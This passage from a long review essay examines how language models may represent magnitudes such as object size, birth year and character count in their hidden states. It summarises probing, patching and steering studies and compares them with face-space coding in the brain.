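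Replacing the whole hidden state also fails to isolate size, because it brings over everything else about the elephant. Patching only the position along the size direction avoids this. In the invented space from the discussion of semantic projection, the mouse is at (1, 1), the elephant is at (5, 5), and their positions along the size direction (0.6, 0.8) are 1.4 and 7. Adding the difference of 5.6 along that direction moves the mouse to (4.36, 5.48), which gives it the elephant's size and leaves the rest of its representation unchanged.

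An experimenter can also steer the model, which means adding a chosen amount of a direction without taking a value from another prompt.

### Why random directions are needed

Pushing a hidden state far enough in any direction can move it outside its normal range, and the answer may then change for reasons unrelated to size. This is a bigger problem with yes-or-no questions, because an edit that makes the model's answers random would change about half of them. Experimenters therefore repeat the edit along random directions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses random edits of the same length as the real one, so that only the direction differs.

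*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a clear result from this kind of test, although it studies whether a model's answers are correct. In one model, steering from one extreme to the other along a learned direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points. The effect was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for a direction at right angles to the learned one.

Comparing effects across models also requires edits of comparable strength. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that the usual unscaled edit shifted the hidden state by 12 to 27 per cent of its length, depending on the Qwen3 model. A larger effect in one model may therefore only reflect a larger shift.

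Comparison with random directions is a fairly weak test, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model uses. A stricter control for size would be a direction for another property of the same objects, such as their kind or age.

### Changing a birth year

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) edited what models say about named people and places. For each of six properties, including birth year, population and elevation, they asked the model about 1,000 well-known people or places, using questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the model's numeric answer and its hidden state at the end of the name.

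They then used partial least squares, a form of regression that finds directions along which the hidden states and the replies vary together. Principal components analysis doesn't use the replies, so the directions it finds may be unrelated to birth year. Seven directions from partial least squares were enough to predict birth year in Llama 2 13B with an R² of 0.91. R² was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation (0.43). Shuffled values and random vectors gave no predictive directions.

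To test whether the model uses the representation, Heinzerling and Inui added varying amounts of one direction to the hidden states around the name, in five layers about a third of the way through the model. This table shows some of Llama 2 13B's replies. The directions are numbered in the order the regression found them, and an edit strength of 0 means no edit.

| Edit strength | Popper's birth year, direction 1 | Popper's birth year, direction 5 | Population of Zittau, direction 1 |
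|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |

The replies mostly rise with the strength of the edit, but in jumps. For Zittau, a small German town, a modest edit makes the model reply with the population of China. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model outputs numbers that are common in its training text, such as the populations of China and the world. Edits along the first birth-year direction also break the order at one point, giving 1619 at a strength of −0.5 before the replies return to the nineteenth century.

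The rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the number in the reply, averaged across 100 people or places left out of the fit, was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Longitude differs from the others because it wraps around at 180 degrees. These correlations are good evidence that the model uses an ordered code for some properties. They don't show whether equal edits change the number by equal amounts, and the jumps in the table suggest that equal edits don't.

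Elevation had the lowest R² of the six properties but responded to editing better than birth year did. A probe's R² therefore doesn't reliably predict how strongly a direction affects the model's answers.

#### Side effects

The edits also changed replies about properties they weren't aimed at. Pushing a person along the birth-year direction moved the reply about their year of death, with a rank correlation of 0.68. That is partly reasonable, since someone born later will usually die later. But side effects were large in general. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. In the 13B model, the figures were 0.85 and 0.58. (The 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the lower values for population and longitude, so it may come from a different calculation.)

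Heinzerling and Inui hypothesize that the smaller model has a general code for small and large numbers, which it converts into a year or a population depending on the question, while the larger model also has codes for particular properties.

A general code for magnitude would complicate any test of object size. If moving the model's representation of "dog" along a supposed size direction made the model give a larger number for the dog's height, the direction might only make it give larger numbers in general. The experimenter would also need to ask about the dog's age or price, and to use questions whose answers aren't numbers.

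### From stating a value to comparing two

A model that uses a birth-year code to state a year might still compare two people in some other way. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* by editing Llama 3 8B's hidden states during comparisons. They asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether one person was born or died before another, and whether one place was further north than another. With the best prompts, it was right about 75 per cent of the time on births and deaths but only 56 per cent on latitude.

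El-Shangiti and colleagues used partial least squares to find directions for birth year, death year and latitude, with an R² above 0.8 for all three. They then added the main direction for each property to the hidden state at the end of the second name and counted how many answers changed. For birth and death years, this changed many more answers than adding random directions did. The difference was much smaller for latitude. They point out that the model was nearly guessing on latitude to begin with, so the edit had little reasoning to change. Latitude is another property that a probe can predict well but the model barely uses, at least for this task.

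El-Shangiti and colleagues counted any change of answer as a success. Cristiano Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Lionel Messi in 1987, so the answer to "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" is yes. Moving Messi's year back to 1980 should change the answer to no, while moving it forward to 2000 should leave it as yes. The measure would count a change to no as a success in both cases. The result therefore shows that the direction affects comparisons, but not that the model compares the edited years correctly. They also didn't explore how the strength of the edit affected the results.

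The edits worked only in roughly the first half of the layers, which is consistent with the mismatch between layers that Cacioli found for numerals.

### How one model compares two numerals

Hindupur and colleagues traced, from start to finish, how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, compares two numbers. They gave the model a worked example followed by a prompt such as "The maximum of 70 and 55 is". It answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

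In one of their patches, the clean prompt had 70 and 55 and the corrupt prompt had 33 and 55. Surprisingly, patching the first number's code into the corrupt prompt made the model answer 33. The patch made the model treat the first number as larger, but the model then copied the first number in the corrupt prompt. The model evidently works out which position holds the larger number before it looks up the number there. Hindupur and colleagues therefore adapted the recovery score to measure how far a patch shifts the logits towards the number in the winning position.

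#### The steps of the comparison

The model first places each number along a direction of its own. The numbers lie on a curve in the hidden states at layer 13, but patching only the position along a single direction produced the predicted answer 94 per cent of the time.

Hindupur and colleagues found this direction using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the answers as predicted. This method can overfit, as a probe can. With 16 examples, they found a direction that worked on all 16 but on only 69 per cent of new prompts, so they used 128 examples to find the direction and tested it on 400 others.

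One attention head in layer 14 then copies the first number's value to the position of the second number. The copy arrives along a different direction, nearly at right angles to the one that holds the second number. Adding the two gives a point on a plane:

*point = (value of first number) × v₁ + (value of second number) × v₂*

If we use the numbers themselves as coordinates, 70 and 55 give the point (70, 55), while 33 and 55 give (33, 55). The line where the two coordinates are equal separates pairs whose first number is larger from pairs whose second number is larger. The plane has only two of the hidden state's 3,584 dimensions, but moving the point across the line changed the model's answer in the predicted way.

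Twelve neurons in the feed-forward blocks carry out much of the comparison on this plane. Six in layer 14 respond only within limited ranges of the two numbers. Some compare the numbers within their range, while others mostly indicate that the numbers fall in it. The other six, in layer 15, combine the results into a comparison that holds over the whole range. They write the answer along a single direction, which encodes which number is larger. Holding these 12 neurons at their original values made patches on the plane much less effective.

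The model uses a similar method for three numbers. At each number after the first, it records whether that number is the largest so far, and an attention head near the end picks out the largest.

#### How much this establishes

Hindupur and colleagues give the most complete account so far of a language model using a magnitude. They go beyond the effect of one direction and show how the model brings two values together and compares them. They claim only that the parts they found are sufficient to change the answer. The model might also reach the same result in other ways.

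The patching experiments also used only numbers with different first digits, at least 10 apart. The model writes one digit at a time, so the researchers had to be able to identify the answer from its first digit. A representation with only nine ordered categories, one for each first digit, could in principle produce most of the patching results. The model's perfect accuracy shows that it can tell 47 from 48, but not that it uses this direction to do so.

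For objects, a similar mechanism would copy the size of the first object to the position of the second and compare the two sizes on a plane. Researchers could look for it with the same method, but the prompt would not contain the sizes, so the model would first have to retrieve them from what it has learned about each object.

### When a model needs the curve

Qwen doesn't need the curve to decide which of two numbers is larger, because a straight scale for each number is enough. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a task where a straight scale isn't enough. Much of the text that models learn from has lines of a fixed width, and a model continuing such text has to predict where each line will break. Its input is tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to keep track of how many characters the line contains.

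Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, represents character counts. They averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay on a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95 per cent of the variation. A linear probe could still read the count with an R² of 0.985, which would normally suggest a straight scale.

Removing those six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. Removing random subspaces of the same size served as the control. A more precise test used a line of 42 characters where the next word was "aluminum". Subtracting the average vector for 42 characters and adding the average for another count changed the model's tendency to break the line accordingly. Making the change only within the six dimensions was enough to produce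 this effect.

#### Detecting that two values are close

The model has to detect when the character count approaches the line width. An attention head does this by comparing two vectors through a kind of dot product, which is large when they point the same way. If both quantities lay on a straight scale, the head could only multiply them. With a width of 50, counts of 20, 45 and 50 would give 1,000, 2,250 and 2,500. The product keeps rising with the count, so it has no peak to mark the approach of the limit.

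If counts and widths lie on a circle, the head can make their similarity peak when a particular number of characters remain. Suppose each character takes up two degrees, so a count of 45 is at 90 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. If the head rotates the counts forward by 10 degrees, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50 and their similarity is 1. A count of 20 ends up 50 degrees away from that width, with a similarity of 0.64. The same rotation lines up a count of 75 with a width of 80, so one head can detect that five characters remain in a line of any width. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, and several heads use different rotations to estimate the remaining space more precisely.

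The extra dimensions also help keep neighbouring counts apart. The model would need vectors of very different lengths to separate 150 values clearly along a straight line, and transformers handle such differences in length badly. A curve can separate neighbouring values while keeping the vectors similar in length.

To make the final decision, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. The two quantities lie in orthogonal subspaces, with only moderate curvature, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. This arrangement is much like Qwen's, so the two studies don't conflict. A straight scale is enough to decide which of two values is larger, but detecting that two values are nearly equal requires a curve.

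If models handle object size in the same way, the part of the representation that matters will depend on the question. Answering "Is a wolf bigger than a dog?" would need only one direction, but answering "Which animal is about the size of a dog?" might depend on the curve. In that case, patching along one direction could have little effect even if the model was using its size representation.

### What probes find and what models answer

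Latitude was one example of information that a probe could read and a model hardly used. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a larger gap with numbers written in different ways. They asked seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models were right between 50 and 70 per cent of the time. Linear classifiers trained on the models' hidden states were right between 93 and 99 per cent of the time on the same kind of question. (OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose hidden states aren't public, answered 94 per cent correctly.)

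Another probe estimated the size of each number. In Mistral 7B, its typical error was about 2.3 per cent on artificial prompts and 19 per cent on scientific papers. Estimates from such probes were too noisy to do better than chance at separating two numbers within about 15 per cent of each other. In four of the seven models, the classifier did much better on these close pairs, which suggests that these models had already compared the numbers internally.

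The prompt partly explains the low scores for answers. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, apparently copying the pattern of the single example they had seen. All the models could compare numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task raised average accuracy from 57 to 92 per cent. Fine-tuning that also rewarded a clear internal comparison raised it to 95 per cent, although one model did slightly worse. The models had the information and could learn to use it, but mostly didn't use it without training.

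Yuchi and colleagues note that they never edited the hidden states while a model was answering, so the study doesn't show which information the models use. Their one clue is that models whose early layers supported better probes also answered more accurately, though this is a correlation across only seven models. The best probes read from later layers, where the information may appear too late for the rest of the network to use it.

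The probes also transferred only partly between notations. A single probe fitted to both ordinary numerals and scientific notation had an R² above 0.998 on each. But a probe fitted only to ordinary numerals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted only to scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary numerals. The joint probe may therefore be combining two scales, as a probe fitted to both animals and vehicles could.

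### Quantities with units

Units provide a sharper test of whether models have a single scale, because the same length can be 110 centimetres or 1.1 metres. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on the sum of two differences:

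*margin = (log of first number − log of second number) + (log of first unit − log of second unit)*

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the difference between the numbers is 1.96 in base-10 logarithms, so 110 cm would be larger if the units were the same. The difference between the units is −2, because a centimetre is a hundredth of a metre. The margin is the sum of the two differences, −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

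The models were accurate when the margin was large and made many mistakes when it was near zero. On its own, this pattern is what we would expect from a model that converts both lengths to a shared but noisy scale. To test that explanation, Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other. These are the R² values for the smallest Qwen3 model comparing metric lengths:

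| What the prediction uses | All comparisons | Comparisons with a margin near zero |
|---|---|---|
| The margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both lengths on a shared scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The figures for the margin in the last column are low partly because these comparisons were chosen to have almost the same margin. The 0.76 is more informative. Knowing which number and which unit was larger predicts most of the variation in the model's preferences, but it would help little in close cases if the model were making random errors on a shared scale.

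A model that followed only these two rules would treat "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m" the same way, because the first number and the second unit are larger in both, and so it would get one of them wrong. Real models are more accurate than this when the margin is large, so they must also take some account of how big the differences are.

Sasaki and colleagues then used patching to test whether the models use these representations. They looked for separate subspaces for the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, patched in the contents of each from a different prompt, and checked whether the answer matched the new combination. This worked better at every layer than patching the two lengths on a shared scale. Patching the shared-scale lengths still did better than chance, so the models seem to represent them to some extent. But the subspaces had 1,024 dimensions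 in total, which is very different from finding a single direction for each difference.

#### What this means for a single magnitude

A model that represented length as a single magnitude would encode 110 cm and 1.1 m almost identically and use that code to compare lengths. The patching results suggest that these models rely mainly on separate information about the number and the unit. A probe for total length could still succeed, because the logarithm of a length is the sum of the logarithms of its number and its unit. The probe would add the two even if the model never does.

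Object names contain neither numbers nor units, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. But an object's kind could act like the unit, and its size relative to others of that kind could act like the number. A model could represent that vehicles are usually bigger than animals and that elephants are big for animals, and answer most questions about size from those two facts. It should then make mistakes when the facts conflict, as with an elephant and a small car. This method would differ from comparing two positions on one scale, but a probe fitted to all objects together would have trouble distinguishing the two methods.

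The experiments also covered only short, immediate answers. A model that writes out its reasoning could convert the units explicitly before comparing.

### Steering judgements about objects

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, come closer to object size. They gave people and two Gemma 2 models three items at a time from a set of 46 roughly spherical plants and artefacts. They asked which of two items was more like the third, in either size or kind. The two criteria always gave different answers. For example, an orange might go with a tennis ball by size but with a watermelon by kind.

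Researchers tried to direct the models towards one criterion or the other, either by stating it in the prompt or by changing the models' internal activity. The internal changes included adding the average difference between hidden states for the two tasks and adjusting the features of a sparse autoencoder. Prompting gave the most accurate judgements.

When the prompt mentioned neither kind nor size, the models favoured kind. Studdiford and colleagues used the models' judgements to draw a map in which similar things lie close together, and compared it with maps drawn from people's judgements of kind and of size. The models' map shared 50 per cent of its variation with the kind map and only 2 per cent with the size map. This fits the prediction from word statistics that kind should dominate size in a model's representations.

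Even when prompting led the models to judge size accurately, their maps didn't match people's well. Studdiford and colleagues suggest that the kind of object influences people's judgements of its size, while the models can judge size without that influence. If so, the poor match doesn't mean that the models fail to represent size.

The study shows that models can select size as the relevant property when asked. It doesn't test whether they represent size on a scale, because the interventions changed which property the model attended to and didn't change any object's size. The success of prompting also doesn't show where in the model the size information is, since a prompt can act on every layer at once.

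*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports steering a model's answer about where an individual object was, for example from left to right, with a success rate of 74 per cent. The locations came from the prompt and the answers were a few named directions, so this is not evidence about whether the model stores magnitudes either.

No study appears to have patched a language model along a size direction and measured how its comparisons of objects changed. In the closest result, removing the size axis from AlexNet, an image network, made it slightly worse at classifying photographs.

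The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run on an open model. An experimenter could fit a size direction to furniture and vehicles, then use it to increase the represented size of "dog" in small steps, asking the model at each step whether a dog is bigger than various other animals. This would test both whether the direction transfers from artefacts to animals and whether the model uses it to compare sizes.

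The order and timing of the changes would show whether the model represents size on a continuous scale or in a few categories. The base-10 logarithms of weight in kilograms are about 1.3 for a dog, 1.8 for a sheep, 2.7 for a horse and 3.7 for an elephant. If each step adds 0.1 to the dog's value on a logarithmic scale, the dog should overtake the sheep after about 5 steps, the horse after 14 and the elephant after 24. If the model uses a few size categories, several comparisons would change at the same step. Steps along random directions or along a direction for kind should produce neither pattern. Enlarging the dog should also leave unchanged the model's answer that it barks.

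## Testing the analogy with face space

No published study appears to compare object properties in language models directly with face space, so the comparison is still mostly informal, though researchers have drawn parts of it. She et al. describe the axis code as a code for objects in general, not only for faces. Kumar et al., who ranked foods by sweetness, wanted to extract Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces from language models.

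Conceptual spaces can describe both faces and objects. In Balkenius and Gärdenfors's account, such a space consists of domains like colour, weight, size and shape, each with its own geometry. A category is a convex region, meaning that anything between two members also belongs to it. One way to form these regions is to assign each thing to the nearest prototype. If a typical cup is 10 cm tall and a typical bucket is 30 cm tall, and only height matters, the boundary between them is at 20 cm.

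Balkenius and Gärdenfors also describe recordings from macaques in which two dimensions explained most of the variation in how a large group of neurons responded to faces. A hidden state could likewise represent knowledge about objects along a few dimensions. But almost any set of things with graded similarities will fit a conceptual space, so being able to describe both neurons and hidden states this way is little evidence that they share a code. More specific predictions follow from the five signatures of face-space coding.

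### Few dimensions

Object size could match at most one axis of face space, so a fairer comparison is with a space that describes whole objects. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) built such spaces for 1,854 kinds of object in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. GPT-3.5 read the names and short descriptions of three objects and chose the odd one out. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 did the same with photographs. The researchers collected about 4.7 million choices from each model, to match a set of 4.7 million human choices.

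They then gave every object a weight of zero or more on each of a set of dimensions, and adjusted the weights until they predicted the choices. The method calculates the similarity of two objects by multiplying their weights on each dimension and adding the products. If a dog and a cat both have weights of 2 for "animal" and 0 for "vehicle", and a bus has 0 and 2, the dog and cat have a similarity of 4, while the bus has a similarity of 0 with either animal and is the odd one out.

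| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly (chance is 33%) | 57% | 63% | 64% |
| Best possible, given inconsistent choices | 65% | 74% | 67% |
| Dimensions with a close human counterpart | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Dimensions needed for any one object | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |

Some dimensions correspond to categories such as food and animals, and others to properties such as hardness, temperature and texture. GPT-3.5 had no dimensions for colour or shape, whereas people had separate ones for "red" and "tubular", among others. Gemini had some for shape but none for particular colours. Both models are several generations old, so newer models may not have the same gaps.

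The models and people have the same number of dimensions only because Du and colleagues chose 66 to match the earlier human analysis. Predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions for both models and people, which is more informative. Sixty is close to the 50 dimensions that Chang and Tsao used for faces, but the dimensions work differently. Every face has some distance between the eyes, whereas most objects have a weight near zero on most of the 66 dimensions.

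Du and colleagues also compared the spaces with fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. GPT-3.5's space matched the distances between brain responses about 60 per cent as well as the space built from human choices did, and Gemini's matched them about 85 per cent as well.

These spaces describe the models' choices, and the hidden states may be arranged differently. Du and colleagues checked this on two open models. The correlation between similarities based on choices and similarities between internal vectors was 0.55 in Llama 3.1 and 0.38 in Qwen2-VL, which accepts images.

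#### A space of rocks

Rocks are a closer parallel to faces because they are all of one kind and every rock has some lightness and some grain size. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked models that accept images to rate, from 1 to 9, the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. They built an eight-dimensional space from each model's ratings, then rotated and stretched it to fit a space based on people's ratings.

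For GPT-4o, the correlation between matching dimensions was 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size. The agreement held along each whole scale, not just at the extremes, as we would expect of graded dimensions. The correlation for red-green hue was only 0.32, but it rose to 0.80 when Sanders and colleagues allowed GPT-4o's space ten dimensions. A property can therefore seem to be missing when the space has too few dimensions.

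Sanders and colleagues also used the spaces in an exemplar model of how people classify rocks. The model calculates a rock's similarity to each stored example:

*similarity = e^(−c × distance)*

The constant *c* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If *c* is 1 and a rock is 1 unit from a stored granite and 2 units from a stored basalt, the similarities are 0.37 and 0.14. In the simplest version of the model, the probability of classifying the rock as granite is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.14), or about 73 per cent.

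The exemplar model predicted people's classifications better with the spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 than with the space from people's own similarity ratings. Noise in the human ratings may explain much of this difference, because most pairs had only one or two ratings. The result doesn't show that GPT-4o stores exemplars, because the exemplar model was predicting people's behaviour.

An experimenter could test whether a language model's hidden states have few dimensions in the same sense as face space by replacing the hidden state for each object with a version rebuilt from a limited number of dimensions. The experimenter would then measure how many dimensions the model needs to keep answering questions about the objects correctly. If that number levels off as the experimenter adds more varied objects, a short list of dimensions is enough. If it keeps growing, the model probably uses different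 dimensions for different kinds of object.

### A space built from words

Face space describes what people see, whereas a model trained only on text learns about objects from what people write. This difference matters more for some properties than for others.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, tastes, consonants, timbres and levels of loudness. The models' judgements correlated significantly with people's in all six. They also reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. Marjieh and colleagues treat such results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains.

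In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) looked for similar structure in the hidden states of open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. At each layer they drew two-dimensional maps of colours, pitches, tastes and emotions. Colours formed a circle and pitches formed an arc. The match with human judgements was generally best at intermediate layers and weakened in later ones, although the structure for emotions was more stable.

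The prompts gave each pitch as a frequency in hertz, so the arc may show only that the models put numerals in order, as Cacioli found. They gave each colour as a code such as #9B081A, whose characters specify amounts of red, green and blue. The colour circle therefore doesn't show that a model represents the colour of a named object, such as a banana.

#### Which human ratings do models reproduce?

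In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate about 4,400 words in the same way as people had. Some questions were about general properties, including size. Others were about how much people experience a thing through each sense, or through actions with different parts of the body.

The table compares how well each model agreed with individual people and how well people agreed with one another. Each figure is the difference between the two, divided by the typical spread, and is positive when the model agreed with people less than they agreed with one another. GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text, while GPT-4 also learned from images.

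| Property rated | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good or bad | −0.61 | −0.17 | −0.79 |
| How exciting or calming | −0.48 | −0.36 | −0.46 |
| Size | −0.30 | 0.50 | −0.61 |
| How easy to imagine | 1.60 | 2.14 | −0.71 |
| Experienced by sight | 1.44 | 2.10 | −0.47 |
| Experienced by smell | 2.26 | 4.85 | 0.30 |
| Experienced by taste | 2.79 | 5.46 | 0.05 |
| Experienced through the hands and arms | 1.16 | 2.19 | −0.40 |

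Both text-only models did well on emotional properties and badly on the senses and actions. Their results for size were closer to those for emotional properties, which gives some support to the idea that a model could learn a size code from text. However, the ratings come from the Glasgow Norms, which Yao and colleagues also used, so "size" also covers abstract words such as "love". One person's ratings are noisy, so a model that gives typical answers can agree with each person more than people agree with one another. The negative figures therefore don't mean that the models were better than people at the task.

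The sensory questions also have little to do with magnitudes. Rating how much people experience an elephant by sight is different from judging how big it looks, and a model could fail at the rating but still judge the size correctly.

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was greatest for properties closely related to vision, which suggests that training on images helped. They can't isolate the effect of images because companies disclose little about how they trained the models. Training on images also can't directly explain why GPT-4 improved so much on taste.

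Models may be able to give better sensory ratings than they do before fine-tuning. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of English words. They then calculated distances between words from the model's ratings and from people's. Training raised the correlation between the two sets of distances from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58, so the model had learned more than the ratings of particular English words. Training on a question-and-answer task helped much less.

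#### Do pictures and descriptions share a space?

People organise pictures and descriptions in much the same way, which is one reply to the objection about perception. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 63 people arranged 100 photographs by similarity, and separately arranged captions for the same photographs. The average distances in the two arrangements correlated at 0.78. The two arrangements predicted other people's brain responses to the photographs about equally well.

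In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) gave captions to language models trained only on text and used the resulting vectors to predict fMRI responses to photographs. In brain areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies or places, the best caption vectors did only slightly worse than vectors from image networks.

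People who read Simkova and colleagues' captions could imagine the scenes, and Bavaresco and colleagues used captions written by people or models that had seen the photographs. Both studies therefore show that a good description preserves much of a scene's structure, but they don't show what a language model can learn about an object's appearance from its name. A caption such as "a man in a hat" also contains little information that distinguishes one man's face from another's, which is the kind of distinction face space was meant to explain.

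People can also acquire new concepts from language alone, as Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that a lack of sensory experience doesn't automatically rule out language models as models of the human mind, and that they should be judged by how well they explain human behaviour. On the evidence here, the comparison with perception is more promising for size than for taste or smell.

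### Straight axes with flat directions across them

If a model uses an axis code for size, changing an object's colour should leave its position on the size direction unchanged. In the invented space from the discussion of semantic projection, the size direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a bus at (9, 2) scores 7. If adding "red" moves the bus by (4, −3), it still scores 7, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. If adding "red" moves it by (4, 0), the score rises to 9.4, so the size score also depends on colour.

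Experiments found that a macaque neuron's response stays the same when a face changes only in directions at right angles to the neuron's axis. The projection onto a direction in a language model has this property by definition, so a test of the analogy has to change the object in the input and not just the activation vector.

A suitable test would fit a size direction to plain object names, then read it at "bus" in phrases such as "a red bus", "a blue bus", "a small bus" and "a large bus". The reading should change clearly with the size words but little with the colours. Repeating this with age, price and kind of object would show how specific the direction is to size. Kind is the hardest case, because a size probe can easily pick it up.

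The evidence is indirect. Grand and colleagues found that lines for different properties were nearly at right angles in static word vectors, but they didn't change the properties of individual objects. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports axis codes for objects in general in the human brain. About 41 per cent of the recording channels tested in the left fusiform gyrus and 44 per cent in the right had one. One channel's axis ran from natural to artificial objects, and another channel, in a neighbouring area, coded animacy. These results extend the axis code beyond faces and macaques, but neither of these two axes represents size.

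#### Single neurons and spread-out directions

Another difficulty is that the axis code describes single neurons, whereas a direction in a hidden state may involve thousands of entries. Balkenius and Gärdenfors offer a general reply, arguing that it is equally valid to describe each neuron by the stimulus it prefers or to describe the whole population's activity as a point in a space.

This reply justifies comparing what the two systems represent, but not how their individual units respond. Successfully decoding a property from many units doesn't show that any single unit has an axis code, in a language model or in a macaque.

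The entries of a hidden state are poor counterparts to neurons in the brain. Later layers use the entries mainly through weighted sums, so we could rotate the whole space, changing every entry, and adjust the weights so that the model behaved almost identically. Neurons in the feed-forward blocks are a better match because each one applies a non-linear function to its input, so we generally couldn't rotate their activations and compensate in the same way.

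An experimenter could record these neurons while the model reads the names of a few hundred objects, and test whether each neuron's activity rises steadily with size or peaks at a particular size. The experimenter could compare these two descriptions as Chang and Tsao did, by how well each predicts the responses to objects left out of the fit. The results may be mixed, as they were for the neurons that Hindupur and colleagues found in Qwen, only some of which were limited to particular ranges of numbers.

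### Is there an average object?

Norm-based coding predicts a special role for the average-sized object, but it isn't clear what that object would be. Averaging 200 heads produces a head, but averaging a teapot, an elephant and a bus doesn't produce a recognisable object. The average size also depends on which objects the experimenter included.

One reply is that faces are only part of a larger space. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* describes a general object space in which faces, animals and fruits occupy different sectors. On this view, areas of the primate brain that respond to faces cover the face sector. The counterpart of face space in a language model would be the region for one kind of object, such as mammals, which does have a meaningful average.

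This reply has two weaknesses. Shi and colleagues found that macaque neurons begin with a general object code but switch to one specific to faces after about 100 milliseconds, so faces may not be just another sector of object space. Researchers also disagree about which dimensions organise that space. According to *Mapping object space dimensions*, a prominent map of the macaque brain uses animacy and how stubby or spiky an object is, but other researchers have proposed size and many other properties.

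Representing an average for each kind of object could help a model interpret language. A "big mouse" is much smaller than a "small elephant", so a reader needs to know the typical size of each kind to interpret "big" or "small". We can't tell from Du and colleagues' spaces whether models use such averages, because a weight of zero there means that a property is absent rather than average.

Measuring how far each animal's hidden state is from the average hidden state wouldn't settle the question either, because medium-sized animals are closest to the average in any evenly spaced code. A better test would be to look for feed-forward neurons whose activity is lowest at the average size and rises for both smaller and larger animals.

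Even then, a curved size scale could produce the same pattern, because a weighted sum can peak or dip in the middle of a curve. Comparing animals with vehicles would help distinguish the two explanations. The average base-10 logarithm of weight in kilograms is 1.6 for a cat, a dog, a sheep and a horse, and 3.8 for a car, a van, a bus and a railway carriage. If the model has a norm for each kind of object, activity should be lowest near 1.6 for animals and near 3.8 for vehicles. If it has one curved scale for all objects, the low point should be at the same weight for both.

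### Distance as distinctiveness

In face space, a face far from the average is easy to recognise because it usually has few close neighbours. If the same holds for mammals in a language model, the model should identify an elephant more reliably than a sheep, which is similar to a goat and several other animals.

Objects are less likely than faces to form one cloud that thins out with distance from the centre. Du and colleagues assigned each object to whichever of 18 categories, such as animals and vehicles, had the closest average. This gave the right category for 83 per cent of objects in GPT-3.5's space and 87 per cent in the human one, compared with about 10 per cent by chance. Objects therefore form clusters, and an object far from the overall average may still have many close neighbours. The same is true of other-race faces in face space.

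A test should therefore stay within one kind of object and measure crowding separately from distance. The experimenter could describe mammals by their weight, diet and habitat, ask the model to name them, and see whether crowding or distance better predicts its errors. At every distance, the set would need both animals that people often write about and animals that they rarely do, since a model might name elephants correctly just because people write about them often.

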